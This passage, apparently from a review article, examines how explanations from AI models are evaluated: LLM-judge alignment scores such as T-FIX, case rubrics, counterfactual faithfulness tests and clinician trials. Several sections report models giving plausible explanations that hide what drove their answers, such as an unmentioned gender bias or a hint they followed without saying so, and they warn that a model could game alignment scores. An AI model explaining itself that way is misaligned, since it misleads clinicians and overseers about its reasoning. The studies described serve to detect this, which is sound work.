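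Explanations for low-risk patients are also hard to score, because all nine sepsis criteria describe signs of danger. Half of the 100 patients in the test belong to the low-risk class. A good explanation for one of them might be that the lactate is normal and the blood pressure steady. But the judge is told to rate a claim as "none" if it contradicts the criterion. In one published example, a raised platelet count gets this rating because the SOFA criterion concerns low counts. A sound explanation of a low risk could therefore score close to zero, which may partly explain why sepsis scores are so poor. Separate averages for high-risk and low-risk patients would show whether it does.

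### Results for six models

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models in January 2026 on 100 examples per task. The table gives the models' scores with the simplest prompt, which asked for an answer and three to five sentences of explanation.

| Model | Mass maps | Supernova | Politeness | Emotion | Surgery | Cardiac arrest | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.901 | 0.845 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 0.538 | 0.539 | 0.425 |
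| GPT-5-mini | 0.844 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.757 | 0.522 | 0.410 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.827 | 0.916 | 0.753 | 0.675 | 0.376 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.742 | 0.630 | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.677 | 0.529 | 0.355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.801 | 0.715 | 0.843 | 0.888 | 0.697 | 0.315 | 0.511 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.836 | 0.668 | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.685 | 0.337 | 0.562 |

Medicine has the lowest scores overall, mainly because of sepsis and cardiac arrest. Surgery scores overlap with those in the other fields. With a different prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.772 on surgery, well above the 0.68 that the paper's text gives as the top of the medical range. No model scores best on every task. GPT-5.2-Pro scores best on mass maps and worst on surgery, while the two Gemini models score best on sepsis and worst on cardiac arrest.

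Each of the other three prompts asked for more elaborate reasoning, telling the model to think step by step, question itself, or break the problem into smaller questions. Averaged over all 42 combinations of model and task, the plain prompt scored 0.71, step-by-step reasoning 0.70, smaller questions 0.65 and self-questioning 0.63. Step-by-step reasoning beat the plain prompt in 19 of the 42, and the other two each did so in only 6.

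These averages do not show that self-questioning makes models reason less like experts. The prompt told each model to describe its questions and answers in three to five sentences, and those sentences became the explanation. A sensible question such as "Could another illness account for the fever?" matches no sepsis criterion. To separate the effects of reasoning and format, a developer could let the model question itself first and then ask for an ordinary explanation.

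### High alignment with the wrong answer

On supernovae, GPT-5-mini scored 0.891 for alignment but identified only 19.1% of the objects correctly. There are 14 possible types, so random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. On emotion, the six models given the plain prompt scored between 0.867 and 0.916 for alignment, and their accuracy ranged from 27% to 41%.

A model can get both results because the supernova criteria mostly describe what an astronomer should look at, such as how fast an object brightens, how long the event lasts and whether it repeats. In a hypothetical example, a model mistakes a type II supernova for a type Ia and cites a sharp rise followed by a slow fade. This observation is correct and on the list, but it fits both types. The astronomers noticed this weakness in the judge's ratings. The judge gave full marks to the claim that a decline at every wavelength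 supports type Ia, but the astronomers would have called the match partial because many short-lived objects fade that way. A high score therefore means that the explanation discusses suitable evidence, which may still not support the answer.

Havaldar and colleagues treat alignment and accuracy as largely independent, but their test could easily have missed a weak link between them. With 100 examples per task, it had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but only a 52% chance for 0.20 and 17% for 0.10.

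The definition of the correct answers further complicates the medical comparison. In the cardiac task, a "yes" means that at least three of four vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure) were far outside the normal range within a two-minute window, not that the patient's heart stopped. The model gets some background on the patient and a two-minute heart trace, which directly shows only heart rate. Most of the expert criteria describe warning signs of cardiac arrest, such as a widening of the spike that each heartbeat leaves on the trace. An explanation could therefore match those criteria perfectly without helping anyone predict the correct answer.

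Sepsis poses a problem because the expert criteria overlap with the label. Havaldar and colleagues labeled a patient high-risk if three conditions held: someone had drawn a blood culture or given antibiotics for at least two hours, the SOFA score was 2 or more, and the temperature had reached 38.0°C. The expert criteria include early cultures or antibiotics, a rise in SOFA score and, as part of SIRS, a temperature above 38°C. A model that uses a culture order in the first two hours is therefore using part of the label's definition, and the judge will rate its explanation as well aligned.

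### How reliable the judge is

Six doctoral students in machine learning, who all co-wrote the paper, checked the judge's outputs on 35 examples, five per task. Two students reviewed each example and marked each output as right (1), borderline (0.5) or wrong (0).

| Stage | Items checked | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 35 | 0.943 | 0.717 |
| Filtering and grouping | 295 | 0.871 | 0.402 |
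| Rating against criteria | 211 | 0.923 | 0.405 |

Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance, is only about 0.40 at the two stages that matter most for the score, despite the reassuring accuracy. Suppose each annotator accepts 90 of every 100 outputs and rejects 10. They would agree on 82 by chance. With a kappa of 0.40, they would agree on about 89, but both would reject only four or five of the same outputs. They mostly agree that the judge does well, but they agree less about where it goes wrong. Kappa tends to be low when errors are rare, so the figure doesn't prove that the annotators were careless. It does mean that 35 examples are too few to show how often the judge fails. Sepsis had the lowest kappa of the seven tasks, at 0.35.

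The annotators had learned from the experts how to judge an explanation, but they had an interest in the result, and they reviewed the judge's output instead of first rating the claims themselves. In interviews, the experts looked at 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the ratings, though the paper doesn't report how often. In medicine, agreement became high only after Havaldar and colleagues had used the experts' comments to revise the prompts, so the interviews partly served to correct the system. A fair test would use examples that played no part in the revisions.

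The experts' objections are more useful than their general approval, because they show what kinds of mistake to expect:

- **Politeness:** The judge handled "please" and "thank you" well but gave full marks to a claim that "we" showed solidarity, when the writer meant an institution.
- **Surgery:** The judge correctly gave no credit for naming a part of the screen, such as "lower right". But some explanations described tissue that wasn't in the picture, and some criteria rely on landmarks that a surgeon can't see in every frame.
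- **Cardiac arrest:** Ratings were often right for incomplete or slightly wrong reasons. One claim treated an age of 30 as advanced.
- **Sepsis:** The judge sometimes still rated vital signs separately when a physician would combine them. The models also confused risk factors for sepsis with criteria for diagnosing it.

The cardiologists also found two nearly identical claims about the regularity of the heart rhythm, which the first stage should have merged. The published prompt template for that stage requires claims to be short, self-contained and accurate but has no instruction about duplicates. In the invented sepsis case, a second version of the heart-rate claim would raise the score from 0.60 to 0.67 (4/6).

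Havaldar and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other judges on three of the tasks. The table shows each judge's average over the six models.

| Judge | Mass maps | Surgery | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Surgery scores well below mass maps when GPT-5-mini is the judge, but slightly above them with either of the other two judges. The claim that medicine is harder than cosmology therefore depends partly on the judge, at least for surgery. The other two judges didn't score sepsis or cardiac arrest, so this test can't show whether the same applies there.

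Havaldar and colleagues conclude that the order of the models is largely stable across judges. On mass maps, all three judges put the two Claude models last. But on surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro comes first with the Qwen judge, second with the Gemini judge and last with GPT-5-mini. Judges may also favour related models. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first on mass maps and emotion with the Gemini judge, but fourth on both with GPT-5-mini. Three tasks are too few to confirm such a bias, but it would be sensible to use a judge from a different company than the model being tested. A difference of 0.05 between two models means little unless a second judge finds it too.

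### Rubrics for individual cases

T-FIX can't penalise omissions because its criteria apply to a task in general and don't specify what a particular patient's explanation must include. An expert can specify this by writing a separate rubric, or scoring list, for each case. For the invented patient, a physician might award 3 points for the SIRS signs, 2 for the lactate and 1 for the shock index. The three-claim explanation that got a perfect T-FIXScore would then score 3/6, or 0.5.

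OpenAI's HealthBench test uses rubrics of this kind to score replies in health conversations. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the test's 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten for each. Havaldar and colleagues place Health-SCORE, a newer set of medical rubrics, in the same category.

With as many criteria per example as HealthBench, the 700 examples in T-FIX would need about 6,800 criteria instead of 78. Someone would also have to write a rubric for each new patient. Rubrics for individual cases are therefore practical for a fixed set of test cases, but not for checking the explanations a hospital's model writes every day. Havaldar and colleagues spent about $1,500 on language model fees for all their experiments.

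HealthBench results also show the risk of relying on averages. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the best models doubled their average score within a year, but worst-case performance was still a third lower and emergencies remained a weak point. T-FIX results are averages too, so a developer should read the lowest-scoring explanations before trusting a good overall score.

*Xpertbench* (2026) uses expert-written rubrics with two refinements that would also suit T-FIX. Experts weight each criterion, and the LLM judge receives one answer that experts have already scored, along with their reasons. Weights would have helped in surgery, where surgeons told Havaldar and colleagues that some landmarks are far more informative than others.

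### Surgeons' own explanations as the standard

Experts can explain the same cases themselves instead of writing criteria, and a judge can compare their reasons with the model's. Pandey, Jawade and colleagues (2026) did this for lung cancer surgery in *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction*. Surgeons with an average of 17.75 years' experience predicted which of 200 patients would have complications and briefly gave their reasons, as they routinely do at work. Three language models wrote remarks on the same patients, and an LLM judge compared these with the surgeons' remarks.

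The judge, a smaller DeepSeek model, rated 43.5% of the remarks by a larger DeepSeek model as completely aligned, compared with 38% for a Llama model and 37% for a model specialised in medicine. It rated nearly all the rest as somewhat aligned. Because the judge is also a DeepSeek model, its higher rating of the larger one may not be independent.

The surgeons' predictions were also often wrong, which is a more basic problem. They identified only 44.86% of the 107 test-set patients who went on to have complications, missing 59. For those 59, the standard was presumably a surgeon's reasons for expecting no complication, so a remark that correctly warned of one would have counted as poorly aligned. It would be fairer to report alignment separately for the cases the surgeons got right.

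Pandey and colleagues also asked a panel of surgeons to compare the two sets of explanations. The panel preferred the language model's remark in some cases and the surgeon's in others, but the paper gives no counts. This design at least lets a model do better than the expert, which is impossible when the expert's text is the standard.

### Asking the judge to imagine a clinician

The simplest approach uses no expert material in the ratings. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital, then had a language model turn the SHAP scores, the patient's notes and a set of clinical thresholds into a short narrative. An LLM judge rated this narrative and a plain text version of the SHAP scores. One criterion, plausibility, was whether a clinician would find the text medically sensible. The judge's overall rating was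 0.807 for the narrative and 0.558 for the SHAP text.

No clinician took part, so the result is only one language model's prediction of what clinicians would like. Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan a study with health professionals and acknowledge that the ratings may depend on the judge. The figures come from 30 runs, and the narratives in every run used the same patient's data, so the narrow margins of error don't show how much the ratings would vary between patients.

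The largest gap was in "sensemaking", where the narrative scored 0.793 and the SHAP text scored 0.270. The definition of sensemaking included constructing "an interpretive narrative", which a list of scores can't do, so the SHAP text was bound to score lower. Fluent prose can also be wrong. In some runs with a smaller model, the narrative included a claim that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs that were not in the record. T-FIX at least has a stage for removing such claims and a list that a physician can read and dispute.

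| Standard | What experts provide | Usable on new cases? | Penalises omissions? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for a task (T-FIX) | One reviewed list | Yes | No | A very short explanation can score 1 |
| Rubric for each case (HealthBench) | A list for every case | No | Yes | High cost |
| Experts' own explanations (Pandey and colleagues) | Reasons for every case | No | Partly | The experts may be wrong |
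| An imagined clinician (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | Nothing for the ratings | Yes | Only if the judge happens to | No real clinician's view |

A hospital testing a sepsis model could combine these methods. It could score every explanation against the task's criteria and use a program to list the criteria that the patient meets but the explanation omits. Its physicians could then write full rubrics for perhaps 50 difficult cases, including some low-risk patients, without seeing the model's explanations. If the two methods rank those explanations differently, the physicians should revise the criteria before anyone uses the automatic score to choose between models.

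## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

An explanation could score perfectly on all these methods and still misdescribe the model. Language models have learned from a great deal of medical writing, so they can produce what a clinician would say about a patient regardless of what led to the prediction.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 0.80, and its explanation cites a raised lactate. A developer sets the lactate to a normal value and reruns the model, and the risk falls to 0.78. She restores the lactate and changes only the hospital site, and the risk falls to 0.45. The lactate claim would score well on T-FIX, but changing the site moved the estimate more than 17 times as far as changing the lactate. Perhaps one hospital in the training data took in sicker patients, so the model partly learned to use the site instead of the patient's condition to estimate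 risk.

Asking experts to rate the explanations would not have caught this. For *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts appeal judgments in India, three practising advocates rated explanations for clarity, linking and usefulness. A lawyer can judge these qualities without running the system, so the ratings do not test whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

### Removing or replacing a feature group

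The basic test works on any model that a developer can run repeatedly:

1. Record the model's output for the original case, as a probability if possible. A final yes or no hides small changes.
2. Replace the features that the explanation cites with reference values, leave the rest alone, and record the new output.
3. Do the reverse, keeping the cited features and replacing everything else.
4. Repeat step 2 with features that the explanation doesn't mention, especially ones that nobody would want the model to use, such as the hospital site or the type of scanner.

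Steps 2 and 3 give two standard measures, which *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses for legal texts. Write $f(x)$ for the output on the full case, $f(x \setminus r)$ for the output without the cited features $r$, and $f(r)$ for the output with those features alone. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

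A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the real reasons lowers the output. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because the real reasons alone nearly reproduce the output. In the sepsis case, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02, which is poor. If lactate alone gave a risk of 0.15, sufficiency would be 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, which is also poor.

The test can miss a feature's effect when another feature is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a model outputs a risk of 0.80 if lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and 0.20 otherwise, and the patient has both signs. Resetting either one alone to normal leaves the risk at 0.80, so a developer who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Resetting both lowers it to 0.20. The developer in the sepsis case should therefore also reset lactate and blood pressure together before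 she calls the lactate claim false. She already knows that the explanation left out something important, because changing the site had such a large effect.

A second problem is that the edited input may be unlike any real case. Few patients have failing organs and a normal lactate, so the model's output for such a patient may reveal little about how it handles real patients. With images, a grey rectangle over the liver could change a prediction because the training images contained no grey rectangles. The developer can reduce this problem by taking replacement values from a similar real patient, or by painting in healthy tissue, as Xiong and colleagues did with X-rays. The developer should also make an irrelevant edit of the same size. If a blank patch in the corner of the image changes the output as much as one over the liver, the editing itself caused the change.

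### Comparing what matters with what the explanation mentions

A written explanation refers to concepts such as "the patient's vital signs", which may be spread over several sentences. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore edit one concept at a time and compare the concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations mention it. They build on Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that language models can write explanations that hide the biases behind their answers.

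In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

The method has four steps. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes edited versions in which one concept is different or missing. The model under test then answers the original and each edited version many times. The researchers calculate how far each edit shifts the answers, and the second model checks which concepts the explanations present as reasons. For a concept $C$ with $k$ edited versions $x_1, \dots, x_k$ of the question $x$, the effect is

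$$\text{CE}(C) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(\text{answer} \mid x_j)\,\|\,P(\text{answer} \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For the nursing question, the effect of gender calculated from the raw percentages is about 0.42, while its mention rate is zero.

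The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mention rates across all concepts. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they mostly mention the concepts with the smallest effects. The table extends the invented sepsis case, using the change in risk as a simple measure of effect.

| Concept | Change in risk | Explanations that mention it |
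|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.02 | 100% |
| Heart rate | 0.10 | 60% |
| Hospital site | 0.35 | 0% |

The correlation is −0.98, which is almost as unfaithful as an explanation can be on this measure.

Matton and colleagues tested the models on 30 patient cases from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and collected 50 answers to each version. They only removed concepts, because it is hard to know what effect a small change in a clinical value should have. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are too wide to rank the models (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), but all three scores are well below 1.

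The individual cases are more informative. In one, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and food. Claude had to choose the best long-term treatment. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They all mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A physician checking those explanations would have found the blood pressure and pulse correctly reported, but learned very little about why Claude chose its answer.

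The method depends on clean edits, and the second model sometimes makes mistakes. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if an editor removes the lactate result but leaves the words "septic shock", a model can still infer that the lactate was probably high. A correlation also ignores the size of the effects. In the cheerleader case, the three effects that the paper prints for GPT-4o are all between 0.02 and 0.04, so GPT-4o's score for that question may partly reflect differences too small to matter.

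### Recent medical studies

Two studies from 2026 report that most of the reasons medical models give can be removed without changing the answer, but this doesn't show that most of the reasons were false.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 MedQA questions and cite five clinical concepts each time. They then deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

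A less worrying explanation is that a model that is confident in an answer supported by several clues will keep it when one is removed, while an uncertain model may change its answer after any edit. One model, OpenBioLLM, gave something other than its usual answer in 27% of runs on unedited questions, and deletions changed its answer 28% of the time, so chance could account for nearly all of its score. Chance can't account for MedGemma's score of 23%, because only 4% of its unedited runs departed from its usual answer. The paper's worked example also raises doubts about the deletions. Two of the three concepts it counts as real causes, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are diagnoses that the model inferred rather than findings in the case, and it is unclear what the researchers removed to test them.

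*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question, so the researchers knew exactly what text to remove. Replacing a quotation with "[REDACTED]" changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and the researchers removed only one at a time. They accept that the result is a lower bound on how much the steps mattered, and that the unusual "[REDACTED]" marker may itself have affected the answers.

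They also conclude that removals helped the answers more often than they harmed them, but accuracy fell slightly for all three models. This is because they compare rates for groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Based on the published figures, removals made roughly 5% of the right answers wrong and corrected roughly a third of the wrong ones, which is equivalent to between four and five questions made wrong and fewer than three corrected.

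Their second experiment is more convincing because they introduced the influence themselves, by adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' almost never did. A hospital could run a similar test by adding a colleague's mistaken diagnosis to the notes and checking whether the explanation cites it as a reason. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

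There is also evidence that models' explanations carry information about the models on average. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked other models to predict how a language model would behave, with and without its explanation. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. However, a physician can't tell from this average whether a particular explanation is misleading.

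### A legal version of the test

A natural way to test a legal explanation is to change the rule it cites. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of each case fixed and changed the legal question. For instance, they asked separately whether the same facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and Article 3, which forbids torture. The prompt told the models to name the rule, and across seven models and four datasets they named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their answers. The verdict changed much less consistently, in 30% to 77% of cases from the European and US Supreme Court datasets and in 43% to 50% of questions about confidentiality agreements.

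Some of these verdicts should have stayed the same, because one set of facts can violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the two correct answers differ. This left 12 cases per model for the confidentiality agreements, and the verdict changed in 50% to 67% of them.

Even this may reflect poor legal judgement more than indifference to the rule. A model that considers the rule every time but is right only 70% of the time, independently for each question, will change its verdict when it gets both questions right or both wrong:

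$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

The models' accuracy on these agreements ranged from 58% to 77%. By the same calculation, that accuracy would produce changes in about 51% to 65% of cases, very close to what the researchers found. The test can't distinguish a model that ignores a clause from one that reads it badly.

Sadhu and colleagues include a control that the medical studies could copy. On one pair of European articles, they reworded the question without changing its meaning, and between 14% and 23% of the verdicts changed. Swapping the article changed between 31% and 59% of them. The difference between these two rates is a better estimate of how much the rule mattered than the rate for swapping alone.

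### Changing a concept in a concept model

Concept bottleneck models make the test easier, because the developer can set a concept such as "ulcer" to absent and see how the prediction changes. If the prediction barely changes, the concept was not a reason for it, even if the explanation displays it prominently.

Editing the "ulcer" value directly checks only the second half of the model, from the concepts to the prediction. To check the first half, the developer has to edit the ulcer out of the photograph. The value for "ulcer" should fall, the other concept values should stay roughly the same, and the prediction should change by about as much as it did when she edited the value directly. A much larger change in the prediction suggests concept leakage, or a connection that bypasses the concepts. *RoentMod* offers a tool for making such edits to chest X-rays to find cues that a model shouldn't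 use. The editing software can leave traces in the image, so the developer should first run a photograph through it without removing anything.

### Whether agreement with experts is the right goal

These tests show which features drive a prediction, but not whether those features should match what experts already know. One argument that they should is that experts can verify only what they recognise.

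Misalignment can also expose a spurious cue, as with the classifier that relied on the scan's background. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting such cues, mentions models that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and a dataset in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip fractures. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on drains may find patients already being treated and miss those who still need help. A radiologist would spot the problem at once if the explanation highlighted the drain, but this works only if the explanation is faithful.

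The argument against alignment is that a model may have found something experts have missed. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade their arthritis as equally severe. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. To test this, researchers trained a network to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologists' grade, using the same collection of X-rays as the knee experiment with concept bottlenecks.

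On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The standard radiologists' grade accounted for only 9% of this gap, while the network's prediction accounted for 43%. The X-rays evidently contained signs of pain that the grade misses, perhaps because doctors developed the grade decades ago with white British patients. The grade and the other features radiologists commonly measure explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. An explanation limited to those features would have left out the other 27%, which may be what made the network worth building.

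Supporters of alignment have a good reply based on the same X-rays. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used them to train networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, though nobody believes that eating beans leaves a mark on the knee. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for beans as moderate and the heat maps as spurious. According to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, the networks relied on cues such as differences in equipment and markers of the clinic, and when the researchers tried to remove these cues, the networks mostly used others instead.

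The pain researchers had checked for this kind of error. Their network still predicted pain better than the standard grade within racial and income groups, and they found no sign that it depended on image artefacts or on one recruitment site. Patients with worse scores also had more pain at later visits. But the network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't say which features of the knee it was using. A doctor who relied on it would have to trust those checks, because she would have no explanation of its predictions to check herself.

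In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On X-rays, including some from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions from body mass index alone scored 0.55, and those from a combination of age, sex, disease and body build scored only 0.65. So models can detect things that experts can't, but few hospitals would want a diagnosis to depend on race.

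An alignment score would probably not reveal such a cue, and removing parts of the image might not either. When the researchers divided chest X-rays into nine squares, the networks could still predict race with any one square removed, and a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image. A diagnostic model could therefore use race while its heat map highlighted the lungs. The study shows that the information is available to diagnostic models, not that they use it. The result may not extend to every kind of image, since *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions from heart ultrasound were less accurate, transferred poorly between hospitals and seemed to rely on known confounders. A developer who suspects the problem should compare the model's errors across racial groups, which doesn't require an explanation of its predictions.

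The pain network and the bean networks would both have scored badly on alignment with expert criteria, so we can't tell from a low score whether a model has made a discovery or learned an artefact. A low score is a good reason to investigate, but training the model to raise it is a poor response. If a developer rewarded the sepsis model for matching expert criteria, the easiest improvement would be to mention lactate more often in its explanations while the prediction still depended on the hospital site.

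Before testing whether an explanation is faithful, the developer needs to decide how large an effect a cited reason must have and how large an effect an unmentioned feature may have. She can then sort explanations as follows.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned with experts** | Show it to clinicians in a trial, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the hospital changes. | Don't present it as the model's reason, however convincing it is. Find the features that drive the prediction, as with the hospital site, and decide whether the model is safe to use. |
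| **Not aligned with experts** | Keep the explanation and investigate the cue. Look for links to scanners, sites or earlier treatment, and test the model at another hospital. If the cue survives, study it as a possible discovery. | Discard the explanation and try another method. It is evidence neither of a flaw in the model nor of a discovery. |

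## Testing explanations on the clinicians who use them

A faithful explanation in terms that experts recognise can still make a clinician's decisions worse. She may find it so convincing that she stops checking the model's advice, or so distracting that she rejects advice she should have taken. Alignment scores and tests on the model can't detect either problem, so researchers have to give clinicians cases with known answers and record their decisions.

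### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Ratings of how clear or useful an explanation seems are the easiest data to collect. The child-welfare screeners' judgement that feature scores were helpful was a rating of this kind, and it doesn't show that they made better decisions. Trust is usually measured by a rating too, but of the model. Agreement is a measure of behaviour, namely how often the clinician's final answer matches the model's, but high agreement is good only when the model is right. Decision accuracy compares the clinician's answer with the correct one, though even this can mislead if a study reports only the average.

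Suppose clinicians in a trial answer a yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases, with advice from a model that is right in 800 of them. The same advice comes with two kinds of explanation.

| | Correct answers when the model is right | Correct answers when the model is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 720 of 800 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 800 (80%) |
| Explanation B | 680 of 800 (85%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 800 (80%) |

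Clinicians make 200 mistakes with either explanation, A or B. With A, they follow wrong advice 120 times and reject right advice 80 times, and with B the numbers are reversed. A therefore causes more over-reliance.

The tie also holds only for a model that is right in exactly 80% of cases. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the model is right, and $a_r$ and $a_w$ are the clinicians' accuracy when it is right and wrong, then

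$$\text{overall accuracy} = p\,a_r + (1-p)\,a_w$$

If clinicians treated the advice as before, they would score 70% with A and 75% with B at a new hospital where the model is right in 60% of cases. If the model were right in 90% of cases, they would score 85% with A and 82.5% with B. A hospital that knows both accuracies can repeat this calculation for its own patients, which it can't do from the 80% alone.

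Some of the 120 mistakes may not be due to over-reliance, because a case that the model gets wrong may also be hard for people. To separate over-reliance from ordinary error, a trial also needs answers from clinicians who received no advice.

Some studies cannot test whether explanations help clinicians recognize wrong advice, because they include only cases in which the advice was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is one example, and the researchers acknowledge this limit. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians agree more with the model will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that would also persuade them to follow wrong advice.

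### Text and heat maps for chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) deliberately included wrong advice. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, though most were not radiologists. Each person read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right in 70% of cases. Participants believed they were working with four different models, but the same image classifier supplied all the advice.

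Average accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map alone. A loss of 7.3 points on 30% of the cases lowers overall accuracy by only 2.2 points, and a gain of about 3 points on the remaining cases is enough to offset it.

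Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Correctness differs from faithfulness, because a statement can be true of the X-ray without having influenced the model. When the advice was wrong but its text explanation ranked in the top half for correctness, participants agreed with the advice 10.1 points more often than they did without an explanation. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung. The radiologists had rated its explanation highly, and it misled participants into agreeing.

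This result is a problem for anyone who relies on alignment scores. An explanation that cites suitable evidence for a wrong answer can still get full marks on T-FIX, as happened with the misidentified supernovae. In a hospital, such explanations may be the most likely to mislead clinicians.

Poor explanations of correct advice also did harm, though less when they were only text. Participants who saw these text explanations were 5.7 to 6.6 points more accurate than those who saw a heat map, with or without text. Text made people more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

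Heat maps did better here than their record at locating disease would suggest. A map that highlights the wrong place is little help in locating the finding, but it can usefully warn clinicians about the model. Text and a map together worked best when right advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. But a hospital can't show only those explanations, because it would first have to know which advice was right.

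Participants' preferences were a bad guide to any of this.

| Condition | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and heat map | 2.05 | 43.1 |

The clinicians ranked text alone first. On average, they judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A developer who chose a design by satisfaction survey would have picked text alone, the design with which clinicians did worst when the model's advice was wrong.

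The differences quoted here are not corrected for the number of comparisons. The study was a single online session, so it can't show whether clinicians learn to distrust fluent text after it has misled them a few times. The text also came from a purpose-built model trained on sentences from radiology reports. Today's general language models write longer, smoother text, which could plausibly increase the effect, but Kayser and colleagues did not test one.

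### Melanoma explanations in dermatologists' vocabulary

Explanations that use a better vocabulary might help clinicians catch the model's mistakes. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a model that detects characteristics from a list approved by dermatologists, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma characteristics. The explanation names the characteristics and outlines where the model detected them.

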